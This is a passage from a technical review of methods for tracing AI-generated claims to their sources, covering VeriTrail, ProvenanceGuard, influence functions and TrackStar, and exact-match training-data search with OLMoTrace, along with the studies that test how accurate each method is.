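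The tracing method is biased towards attributing errors to the orchestrator. It works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first model whose own step fails, so it misses earlier mistakes behind the same sentence. If a note-taker drops a citation and the orchestrator uses the uncited note, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The percentages therefore count errors by the last step that could have prevented them, which may not be where they began.

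Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. On a larger set of 50 tasks, replacing the research notes with snippets from the cited pages raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the true gains could be much smaller or larger.

### How VeriTrail traces a claim

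Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, developed a more general way to trace claims at Microsoft, and presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. VeriTrail needs a record of every text that a system read or wrote. It arranges these texts in a graph, with an arrow from each text to any text that a model wrote from it. Each text also has a stage number, from the original sources to the final answer. VeriTrail then checks the answer as follows:

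1. A language model splits the final answer into claims, and VeriTrail checks each one separately.
2. It collects the texts that the system used as direct inputs to the answer and numbers their sentences. A language model picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. A program discards any sentence number that does not exist, so the model cannot invent evidence.
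3. A language model gives a verdict on the claim: fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
4. VeriTrail moves back one step and repeats the check. After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it goes back from all the texts it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
5. It stops when it has traced the evidence to the original sources, when it runs out of texts to check, or after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

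If a claim fails, VeriTrail looks for the last point at which the verdict was still "fully supported". The texts that supplied the evidence there support the claim, but their own inputs do not, so the error probably entered when a model wrote those texts. If no earlier text supports the claim, the error entered in the final answer.

Microsoft's blog post on VeriTrail gives two examples from GraphRAG, a system that extracts people, organisations and other entities from documents, writes reports on groups of related entities, drafts partial answers from the reports, and merges them. One answer mentioned legislative efforts to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the US. VeriTrail traced this through a partial answer, a report and an entity description to a news article about a proposed cap on insulin prices in North Carolina. Another answer said that problems with repairing electric-car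 batteries were contributing to weak car sales in China, but the partial answer behind it said only that they "may also contribute". VeriTrail rejected the claim at two successive steps and located the error in the final answer.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on two collections of claims. The first had 734 claims from a model's summaries of 22 books, which it wrote by summarising sections and then summarising those summaries. The second had 560 claims from GraphRAG's answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles, with about 114,000 texts in each graph. People had labelled 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims as not fully supported. Metropolitansky and Larson compared the method with others, including retrieving the 15 source passages most similar to each claim, and giving a model the whole book or as many of the articles as would fit.

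| Method | Unsupported claims caught (books / news) | Flagged claims that were unsupported (books / news) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failed check | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Retrieving 15 passages | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with all the sources | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% |
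| GPT-4.1 Mini with the sources that fit | 17.7% / 29.1% | 68.0% / 60.7% |

VeriTrail had the best overall scores, but its users have to accept either more missed errors or more false alarms. On books, its advantage came mainly from having a language model select the evidence, rather than from the graph. When the researchers kept the backward steps but chose evidence by similarity search, the method still beat plain retrieval on news but generally did worse than plain retrieval on books.

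VeriTrail traced most of the errors it located to steps where a model merged texts. For books, 20% entered in the summaries of single sections, 47% in the next round of summaries and 32% in the final one. In GraphRAG, the largest share, 41%, entered in the reports on groups of entities. This fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that models do well with one page and badly with several. But people had labelled only the final claims, so the tests measured the accuracy of VeriTrail's verdicts on those claims, not whether it traced errors to the right stage. Different versions of VeriTrail found similar distributions of errors across the stages, but this could also happen if they shared a bias.

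### Right claim, wrong source

A report can contain a well-supported claim and still credit the wrong source. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-source conflation. Suppose a medical agent reads a patient's chart and a summary of a clinical trial, and then writes that, according to the chart, the diabetes drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. The trial supports the claim, but the chart does not. A checker that pools everything the agent read will find support in the trial and accept the sentence.

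Zhan and colleagues measured a closely related error in six research agents, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. For 7% to 21% of claims, the agent cited a page that did not support the claim, even though it had retrieved another page that did. The researchers chose questions that tend to cause errors, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

ProvenanceGuard checks answers from agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to databases and other tools. It keeps each tool's output separate and labelled, and splits the agent's answer into claims small enough to check individually. For each claim, it finds the source whose text is closest in meaning. A language model judges whether that source supports the claim, and a program checks that any numbers, dates and identifiers in the claim also appear in the source. A classifier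 combines these signals to estimate the probability that the source supports the claim, and the claim passes at 0.65 or above. ProvenanceGuard then compares the source it found with the kind of source that the answer names or implies, such as a chart or the medical literature. If any claim fails either check, ProvenanceGuard blocks the whole answer and sends it for repair.

In a test on 361 claims from 40 runs of a medical agent, ProvenanceGuard blocked 99% of the claims it should have blocked, and 67% of its blocks were right. On a combined measure of the two, it scored 0.80, against 0.78 for MiniCheck, a checker that pools the evidence. The difference was not statistically significant. Unlike MiniCheck, ProvenanceGuard also identifies the source of a claim, and it did so correctly for 86% of the claims that had one. Each of these claims had at most two possible sources. On a harder test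 with many similar sources, it found the right source only 50% of the time, and 39% of the time when the alternatives included charts on the same topic or for the wrong patient.

The researchers also planted 50 conflations by swapping the source named in a sentence, and ProvenanceGuard caught them all. These were easy cases, each with one explicit swap between a chart and the literature. Because ProvenanceGuard compares kinds of source, it could miss a fact that comes from one patient's chart but is credited to another's. The recorded runs can't show how often conflation happens naturally, because each run drew on only one kind of source.

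ProvenanceGuard blocked 173 of 281 answers. All 173 passed after repair, but in 144 of them the system had replaced the content it could not verify with a cautious non-answer.

### What a full log adds, and what it costs

A citation in the final answer lets an overseer check whether a page supports a claim, and a log of the intermediate steps can also reveal bad research behind a right answer. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs from two agent systems using three language models. Experts marked the places where an agent relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its answer. They found at least one such judgement in 68% of all runs and in 37% of the successful ones. An overseer who checked only the final answer would have passed those successful runs, although the same kinds of mistakes could produce a wrong answer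 next time.

A log can also preserve the text that the agent read. Hirsch and colleagues used their logs to identify invented web addresses and to check claims without fetching the pages again, since a page might have changed or moved behind a paywall. But a log does not prove what caused a claim. VeriTrail finds a path of supporting sentences from source to answer, but like a citation, that path can be correct even if the model relied on something else.

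Checking a log takes money or expert time. With GPT-4o, VeriTrail cost $0.90 to $2.12 per claim at 2025 prices, compared with $1.65 to $2.41 for human checkers. GraphRAG's answers contained 28 claims on average, so even the cheaper setting cost about $34 per answer. Cheaper models cost $0.06 to $0.14 per claim. Wang and colleagues' seven experts each spent over 300 hours, which comes to at least 45 minutes per run, even though language models had already suggested where the errors might be.

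Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues' checker agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. VeriTrail accepted that a character in a novel was married to a man because she was eager to see him again. It also accepted that Nvidia worked with other "tech giants", although the articles never described the partners that way. There, the checker had relied on background knowledge, one of the faults it was supposed to detect.

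Finding where a run first went wrong is harder still. Wang and colleagues gave four language models 1,000 runs that each contained an error. When simply asked to find the errors, the models identified the first one in 10–16% of runs. The runs averaged about 12 segments, so picking a segment at random would succeed at least 8% of the time. The researchers' method, DRIFT, lists the claims an agent makes, checks the evidence for each, and traces which later steps depend on them. With DRIFT, the models identified the first error in 20–24% of runs.

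Outsiders often cannot get a complete log of an agent's steps. Zhan and colleagues found that commercial research agents generally lacked structured logs, so the team reconstructed the steps from what the products displayed on their web pages. An auditor who works this way can check only the steps that the company chooses to display.

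## Can influence functions find the training data behind a claim?

When a model answers from memory, there are no retrieved pages to log, and the only possible sources are the documents in its training data. Measuring each document's influence exactly would require retraining the model once without each document, which for OLMo-2-32B would mean 3.2 billion training runs. An influence function uses the finished model to estimate the result of each run. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

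### From retraining to a formula

The formula uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list of numbers that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, is a table with one row and one column per parameter. It gives the curvature of the loss, meaning how the gradient changes as the parameters change.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over all *n* training documents. Training looks for the θ that makes J as small as possible. To study a document *d*, add its loss again with a small weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(*d*, θ). Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the document's share of the average, which removes it. The estimate then follows in four steps:

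1. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(*d*, θ) = 0.
2. This must stay true as ε changes, so θ has to move. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(*d*, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(*d*, θ).
3. Multiplying by −1/*n* gives the estimated shift in the parameters when training leaves out *d*, which is (1/*n*) H⁻¹∇L(*d*, θ).
4. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the answer *a* gives the estimated change in that loss:

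influence of *d* on *a* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇L(*a*, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*, θ)

The raised T means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. As in the exact definition, a positive value means the answer becomes less probable without the document.

A document scores high if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more probable without raising the loss on the other documents much. H⁻¹ accounts for the other documents. In directions where the loss curves steeply, removing one document barely moves the parameters. Koh and Liang demonstrated the effect of H⁻¹ with a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise another 7. When they included it, many of those images turned out to make recognition worse.

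### A model with one parameter

Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model is a single number θ that should lie close to all three. If the loss on each number *x* is (θ − *x*)²/2, the best θ is the mean, 5. Removing the 9 lowers the mean to 3, so the true shift is −2. The influence function estimates this shift by dividing the gradient of the loss on 9, which is 5 − 9 = −4, by the Hessian, which is 1, and by the number of training examples, *n* = 3. The estimated shift is −4/3, or about −1.33.

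The estimate is too small because H still includes the curvature that the 9 contributes. Without it the curvature is 2/3, and dividing −4/3 by 2/3 gives exactly −2. With a billion documents, each one contributes so little curvature that this error hardly matters. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They retrained it without each of the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one prediction, one at a time. The estimates closely matched the actual changes.

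Repetition causes a bigger error. Add a second 9 to the data, so that the mean is 6:

| Training data | Removed | Actual shift in the mean | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | the 9 | −2 | −1.33 |
| 2, 4, 9, 9 | one 9 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 2, 4, 9, 9 | both 9s | −3 | −1.50 |

In the set 2, 4, 9, 9, removing either 9 lowers the mean by 1, because the other 9 still raises it. The two single removals add up to a drop of 2, but removing both 9s lowers the mean by 3. If the set had a hundred 9s instead of two, removing one would lower the mean by about 0.001, and removing them all would lower it by 5.88. The hundred single removals would add up to only 2% of that drop.

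This is why pages that repeat a common fact, such as the date of the Space Needle, can each score close to zero. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the formula is a first-order approximation suited to small changes, while removing a group of training examples can change the parameters a lot. Their second-order version gave more accurate estimates for linear models.

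### Making the formula work for large models

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, nevertheless applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which works in four steps:

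1. Replace H with a similar table, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. Add a small constant to its diagonal, called damping, so that the inverse exists.
2. Treat the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one smaller table per layer. Grosse and colleagues included only the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the parameters.
3. Replace each layer's table with two much smaller ones. A weight's gradient combines the signal that enters the layer with an error signal that comes back from its output, and EK-FAC assumes that these vary independently. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, and the two small ones have a million each.
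4. Use the small tables to find the main directions in which the layer's gradients vary, then measure the actual variation along each direction and correct the curvature to match.

Researchers need to do this only once per model. Computing a gradient for every training document takes more computation, about as much as training the model. The full gradients are also too large to store, so researchers would have to recompute them for each new question. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One was to pick 10,000 candidate passages by keyword search, but this misses any document that influenced the answer without sharing its words. The other was to compress the gradients of hundreds of answers and compare them all with each training passage in a single pass. Even then, they could search only a fraction of the training data.

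They found that influence was spread over many passages, and no small group of them accounted for a typical answer. They also found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a passage that names George Washington before mentioning his office could score near zero, although it supports the answer just as well.

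Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar, which can search the whole training set repeatedly. It compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are, and stores the result. It also corrects for curvature and scales every gradient to the same length, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages with large gradients would fill the top results. A passage's influence score is the similarity between its stored gradient and the answer's gradient. The stored gradients for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

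In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) estimated how much storage the index would need for a frontier model of that time. It would hold 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion training sequences, or about 983 trillion numbers in total. That is roughly one petabyte at one byte per number, or four petabytes at four bytes. Building the index would take about as much computation as one pass of training. They judged this feasible for a large AI company but warned that nobody knew how accurate such compressed estimates would be at that scale. Some substitutes need fewer computing resources and don't use gradients at all, such as searching the training data for matching text.

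### What the estimates measure

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Neural networks have many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this affects influence estimates. They removed 20 training examples, one at a time, retrained image classifiers and other small models after each removal, and compared the results with the estimates. The two agreed well for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

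Most of the disagreement had three causes. Retraining from scratch can end at a different low point, whereas the formula describes a small change to the finished model. Damping keeps the estimated parameters closer to their old values than retraining would. And if the original training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training rather than the removed example. The first-order approximation and the inexact inverse caused much smaller errors.

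Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished parameters θˢ and finds the θ that minimises:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ D(new prediction *i*, old prediction *i*) − (1/*n*) L(*d*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D measures how far the model's prediction on training example *i* has moved, and λ is the damping. The middle term favours worse performance on document *d*, while the other two penalise changes to the model's predictions and parameters. In effect, the model partly unlearns document *d* and otherwise changes little.

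The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in loss for five networks that classify handwritten digits. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
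| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual correlations with retraining are noisy because there were so few removals, but none is close to the PBRF figures. Later work has largely accepted the diagnosis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates for groups of documents against the PBRF rather than retraining.

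Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, and that retraining is a flawed standard because it mixes in the effects of extra training. But the difference matters when looking for the source of a claim, because partly unlearning a document after training is not the same as never having seen it. A document seen early in training could have large effects by shaping how the model represents a whole subject, and a small adjustment at the end would miss them. Grosse and colleagues expected their method to miss changes of this kind, and they also validated EK-FAC only against the PBRF.

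Some newer methods follow the training run step by step instead of using only the finished model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested them by dropping an example from one training step and repeating the rest of the run. They found that earlier versions assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one developers now use. Correcting this raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, depending on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. Accuracy fell as more training steps followed the dropped example, so these methods may work less well for tracing what a model learned early in a long run.

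### Influential passages often do not state the fact

In a test by Chang and colleagues, BM25 found support for far more facts than TrackStar did, but the passages TrackStar found had far more influence on the model. The team searched the whole training set of their 8-billion-parameter model for about 5,400 facts, using these two methods and a third, Gecko, a model that finds passages with similar meaning. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact, and how much the right answer's probability rose on average after one more training step on each of those passages.

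| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences selected using TrackStar raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

The influence test favours TrackStar somewhat because both use gradients. TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients, and the test takes a training step, which moves the parameters along a gradient. The test also measures what the model would learn from a passage now, rather than what it learned from that passage before. If the model learned a fact early and thoroughly, it would learn little more from a page that states it.

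Many of TrackStar's top results were recognisably related to the answer but didn't state it. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the fact that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was the biography of a professor called Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed the place from the man's name. Other results were noise, such as a podcast page for the fact that Cadillac started in Detroit.

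They also traced 1,592 answers that were scored as wrong on the benchmark. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer, but often that answer was an acceptable alternative. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, and the benchmark's listed answer was "comedian". Most of the top passages for the wrong answers matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations. If so, there may be no false document behind these errors to find and correct.

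TrackStar lost its advantage on influence in a different test. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and traced whole sentences it had written. A training step on TrackStar's top ten passages changed the probability of the sentence by 8.9% of its original value, about the same as ten random passages (8.8%). BM25's top ten changed it by 57%. This result does not directly contradict Chang and colleagues' result, because the test counted falls in probability as well as rises and left out TrackStar's correction for the type of question. But it casts doubt on whether gradient methods always find more influential text than keyword search.

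Berdoz and colleagues' own method briefly trains the finished model towards and away from a sentence it wrote, then looks for the training passages whose losses change most. To test the method, they deleted up to 100 passages from the training data of another small model and retrained it. Deleting the passages their method chose raised the loss more than deleting those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar, but the test covered only four sentences.

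### A test with the facts removed

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published the most careful test so far of whether influence functions find the text from which a model learned a fact. They trained one model on a full corpus and a second on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to a set of facts. If only the first model got a fact right, they took the removed sentences to be its source and checked whether influence functions ranked them near the top.

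The models were small, using the GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium architectures (roughly 125 million and 350 million parameters). Training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To study facts, the researchers used two models, one trained on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text (Common Corpus) and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact linked two entities, as in "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", and the researchers tested only facts whose entities appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question.

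To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also deleted sentences that mentioned just one of them, unless that entity was very common, because removing every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy with the full corpus | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Drop after removal | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
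| Facts that only the full model knew | 52 | 261 |
| Best precision in the top ten | 35% | 26% |

Filtering changed which facts the models knew more than it changed their overall accuracy. The first full model, with an accuracy of 18.8%, knew about 113 facts, and its filtered counterpart missed 52 of them, or nearly half. On Wikipedia the share was about 40%. Overall accuracy fell only slightly because the filtered models got other facts right that the full models had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name such as Warsaw stopped it from competing with the right answers to other questions. Chance may also have contributed, because the two models in each pair saw their data in different orders and the researchers trained only one pair per corpus. Removing the sentences therefore affected many facts, but the filtered models could still answer more than half of those the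 full models knew.

The researchers then ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences by influence. To focus on the fact itself, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The best method's precision, the share of its top ten sentences that mention both entities, was only 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. If some of the facts disappeared by chance, the removed sentences were not the source of those facts, and the precision figures may understate how well the methods work.

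On Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences chosen by K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences that mention only one are far more common in the corpus, and they can raise the probability of a name whatever the question is. Some of the high scores are probably an artefact of the method. About 22% of the top results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

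The methods did better on grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the construction being traced. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, but many of the other results were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Influence functions therefore find relevant text, but it may not be what a person would expect.

Larger models may behave differently, since the gap between influence and support narrowed as models grew in Chang and colleagues' tests. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work with EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

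### Repeated facts and misleading lookalikes

In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues directly tested how repeating a fact across documents affects attribution in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Because the facts appeared nowhere else, the researchers knew which documents had taught the model each fact. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and measured what share of these documents each method ranked at the top.

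When each fact had one document, a gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents, but when each had 50, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Yu and colleagues then added documents that were worded like the test questions but concerned other functions. TRAK's score dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's fell too. The other gradient methods did poorly throughout, while BM25, a keyword search method, did well because each function had a unique name to search for. Ordinary facts have less distinctive wording, so keyword search would probably do worse on them.

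Part of the problem lies in how the methods score a document. Only a few tokens in it state the fact, and averaging over the whole text drowns them out. The usual loss makes this worse. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right token, then:

gradient of −log *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

When the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size. The token that states the fact then adds little to the influence score, even if the model learned the fact from it.

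Yu and colleagues fixed this by using the loss on the right-hand side, which has no such factor, and by counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact plus lookalikes, the simplest gradient method went from finding 1% of the right documents to all of them. Across methods and settings, the gains were 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results in retraining tests on a separate set of facts, so some of the gap between influence and support in earlier studies may come from poor scoring. But these results all come from fine-tuning, and a fact from pretraining can be spread across far more documents.

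### Different methods give different rankings

If several methods picked out the same documents, a developer could be more confident in the result. Schoenegger and Roth's *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods compared documents by their gradients, the model's internal states, the meaning of the text or shared words.

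The researchers tested how well each method's scores predicted which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only methods of the same type consistently predicted each other with more than 75% accuracy. Among methods of different types, only word-overlap and text-meaning methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. Gradient methods and text-meaning methods produced almost unrelated rankings. The pattern was similar across models and tasks.

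Two methods can predict each other's scores well and still return different lists. The test fits a new conversion between their scores for each question, and that conversion can reverse the order. Schoenegger and Roth found that simple gradient methods and influence functions with a Hessian predicted each other well, although their overall rankings had almost no correlation.

The study did not test which method was right, and low agreement is unsurprising when some methods measure influence and others find similar text. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a model's training data.

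### What an influence score says about a claim

Suppose an influence method ranks a page about Seattle hotels first for the claim that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair. The score is an estimate that the finished model would be less likely to make the claim if it partly unlearned that page. The page might never mention the fair, and a keyword search is more likely to find one that does.

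A low influence score does not rule out a document as a source of the claim, because other documents may repeat the fact. For the same reason, deleting the top-ranked document would probably not change the model's answer. To find out whether the model learned the claim from a group of documents, a developer would have to retrain it without the whole group, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with small models. Influence scores can suggest which documents to put in the group, especially those that a keyword search would miss.

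## How else can an answer be tied to the model's training data?

Influence scores take a lot of computation, and the passages they rank highest often don't state the claim. A developer who has the training data can more simply search it for the words of the answer, or for text with a similar meaning. Developers can also make answers traceable in advance, by training the model to name the documents it learned from or by keeping some of its knowledge outside the parameters.

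### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace, the tool that found the Space Needle sentence in an OLMo model's training data, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. It takes a finished answer and works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer, called a span, that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or split a word.
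2. It keeps the most distinctive spans. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data, so long spans with rare words get the lowest products. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges spans that overlap, and snippets that come from the same document.
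5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the question and answer together as the query.

Step 1 is the hard one, because the training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace avoids reading through them by using a sorted index of text endings, known as a suffix array. An ending is everything from one position to the end of the text, so there is one for every token. Suppose the training data were just "the tower was built for the fair". The index would list its endings in alphabetical order:

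- built for the fair
- fair
- for the fair
- the fair
- the tower was built for the fair
- tower was built for the fair
- was built for the fair

Suppose the answer contains "built for the king". In the list, this phrase would go between "built for the fair" and "fair". The ending that shares the most opening words with it must be one of those two neighbours, and here it is "built for the fair", which shares the first three words. One lookup therefore finds the longest match that starts at a given word. Each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, and about 40 halvings are enough for each of the 12 parts of the real index. The program repeats the lookup from every token of the answer, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one.

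Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations. The steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer, for answers of about 458 tokens, on a machine with ordinary processors and 40 terabytes of fast disks. The tool doesn't compute gradients or run the language model.

Building the index takes most of the computing resources. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) wrote their own version of the tool because the full code was not public, and describe it in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. Indexing the roughly 6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3, a later model, took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours and 52 terabytes. They checked their version with 360 queries copied from training documents. It found the exact text every time and the original document in 357 cases. In the other three, the text appeared in more than ten documents, so the tool showed a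 different selection. Unlike an influence score, which is an estimate, a match shows that the words are in the training data.

A matching document may not be useful. A human expert scored the top documents from an early version of OLMoTrace from 0 (wrong topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o's scores for the same version averaged 1.73 and 1.28. Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's scores to tune the tool, and the final version averaged 1.82 and 1.50. Since GPT-4o also scored the final version, some of that gain may reflect biases in its scoring. The scale also measures only relevance, so a page that contradicts the answer could score 3.

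OLMoTrace therefore provides text match. It also provides some of what custody requires, because users can look up the web address where the text was collected for most web documents. The address doesn't establish who wrote the text or whether anyone has changed it. Liu and colleagues warn against reading matches as causes or evidence, but they defend the method with the rule of thumb that documents sharing an answer's wording probably influenced it. The evidence for that rule is mixed, since keyword search was worse than a gradient method at finding influential passages in one earlier test and better in another.

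### What exact matching misses

Exact matching fails when a model rewords what it copies. This is common in code, where a model may reproduce a function but rename its variables to suit the user's program. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) simulated this by cutting fragments from known files and replacing some of the frequently used names with random strings, then searched 100,000 files for the originals.

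The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all searches. A search scores 1 if it ranks the right file first, 1/2 if it ranks the file second, and so on. The hybrid, the researchers' own method, uses a small model to turn each piece of code into a list of numbers, picks the 100 files whose lists are most similar to the fragment's, and re-ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the fragment.

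| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Every renamed variable breaks a long match into shorter pieces, and many files share those pieces. OLMoTrace does better on fragments of seven tokens because they rarely contain a renamed variable. In the hybrid, a new name stops only a few of the short sequences from matching. The gap between the two methods may be somewhat exaggerated, because all of OLMoTrace's fragments went through the renaming procedure and only half of the hybrid's did. People wrote all the code in the test, so the results don't show how often models rename what they copy.

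Long matches are rare in ordinary prose. Barmina and colleagues had three open models continue sentences that did not appear in their training data. The longest span that an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, or roughly half a sentence to a sentence. When the researchers supplied the first 50 tokens of a training document, the average rose to between 25 and 32. With no prompt, most of the models reproduced about as much training text as they did from those openings, but it was mainly software licences, code and templates. Phrases in a model's answer to a question will therefore usually match the training data, but the claim as a whole may match nothing.

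The decision, the part of an answer that matters most, may be the hardest to match to training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced 26,382 English answers in which OLMo-2-32B judged moral questions, such as whether someone's excuse was reasonable. About 3.1% of the tokens matched training text. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Right and wrong answers contained almost the same amount of matching text.

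Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalises from its training data rather than reproducing memorised judgments. The figures only weakly support that conclusion. A decision is only a word or a digit long, so it could never contain many of the matched tokens. OLMoTrace also discards the less distinctive spans before the count. And a model could have learned a verdict from a page that words it differently. The figures do establish that text matching is of very little use for finding where a short verdict came from.

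These methods all require the complete training data, which most companies keep private. Barmina and colleagues point out that the methods therefore can't be used even on most models whose parameters are free to download.

### Steerling-8B's concept layer

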